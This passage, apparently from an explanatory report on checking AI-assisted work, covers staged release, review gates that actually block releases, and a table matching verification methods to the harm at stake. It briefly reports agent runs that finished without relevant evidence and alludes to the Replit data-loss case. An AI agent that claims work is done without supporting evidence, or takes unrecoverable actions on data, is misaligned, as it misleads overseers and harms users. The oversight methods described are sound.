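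Staged release limits the harm from faults that other methods miss, but only if someone notices them. Suppose the shop sends 5% of its 10,000 monthly orders through the new checkout. If one order in 200 combines both offers, two or three customers a month will pay too much. The shop would notice a crash, but it might miss a $2 overcharge unless it compared the new checkout's totals with the old one's or recalculated a sample by hand. As the Replit case showed, it should also try restoring its data before it needs to.

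Some arrangements apply to the agent instead of the reviewer. In a small exploratory test, Xu and Wu required the agent to submit a plan first and pass a separate checking stage before it could finish. Across 20 tasks, 8.3% of runs had no relevant evidence, compared with 18.9% on the same tasks when the agent could work as it liked. The general reminder described earlier takes almost no effort to add, and it helped a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as much as the detailed feedback had helped the first, though this result also rests on only 20 tasks.

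None of these arrangements works if a reviewer's objection has no effect. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, where a release can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from effective gates, where a rejection stops the release. A company can find out which kind it has by rejecting a harmless test change and checking whether it is released anyway.

### Matching the method to the stakes

A team can't apply every method to everything, and for many artefacts it would be wasteful to try. The choice of methods depends mainly on how much harm an undetected fault could do and whether anyone could undo the harm. For a CAD model, the options also include prototypes and CADTests. The table gives a starting point, which is a judgment based on the evidence above. Nobody has tested the combinations of methods as a whole.

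| Worst likely result | Example | Reasonable grounds for confidence | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance that the user can undo | A script that renames photographs | A trial on copies of a few files | Keep the originals and look at the result |
| Wrong public information | A café's website | A look at each page on a phone and a computer | Know the right opening hours and prices |
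| Lost money or leaked personal data | The online shop | Test orders that combine offers, an attempt to read other customers' data, staged release and a backup that someone has restored | State the pricing rules, and have a specialist check payments and access |
| Failures in many other programs | Bun | A broad test suite that existed before the new code, AI reviewers that don't see the author's reasoning, staged release and trials by outside users | Know the code well enough to read the riskiest parts and diagnose what gets through |
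| Injury, or damage that nobody can undo | An offshore platform or the control software of a medical device | Proof of the critical properties where possible, separate calculations, physical tests and safety margins | Write and defend the specification, question the assumptions and take responsibility for the decision to release |
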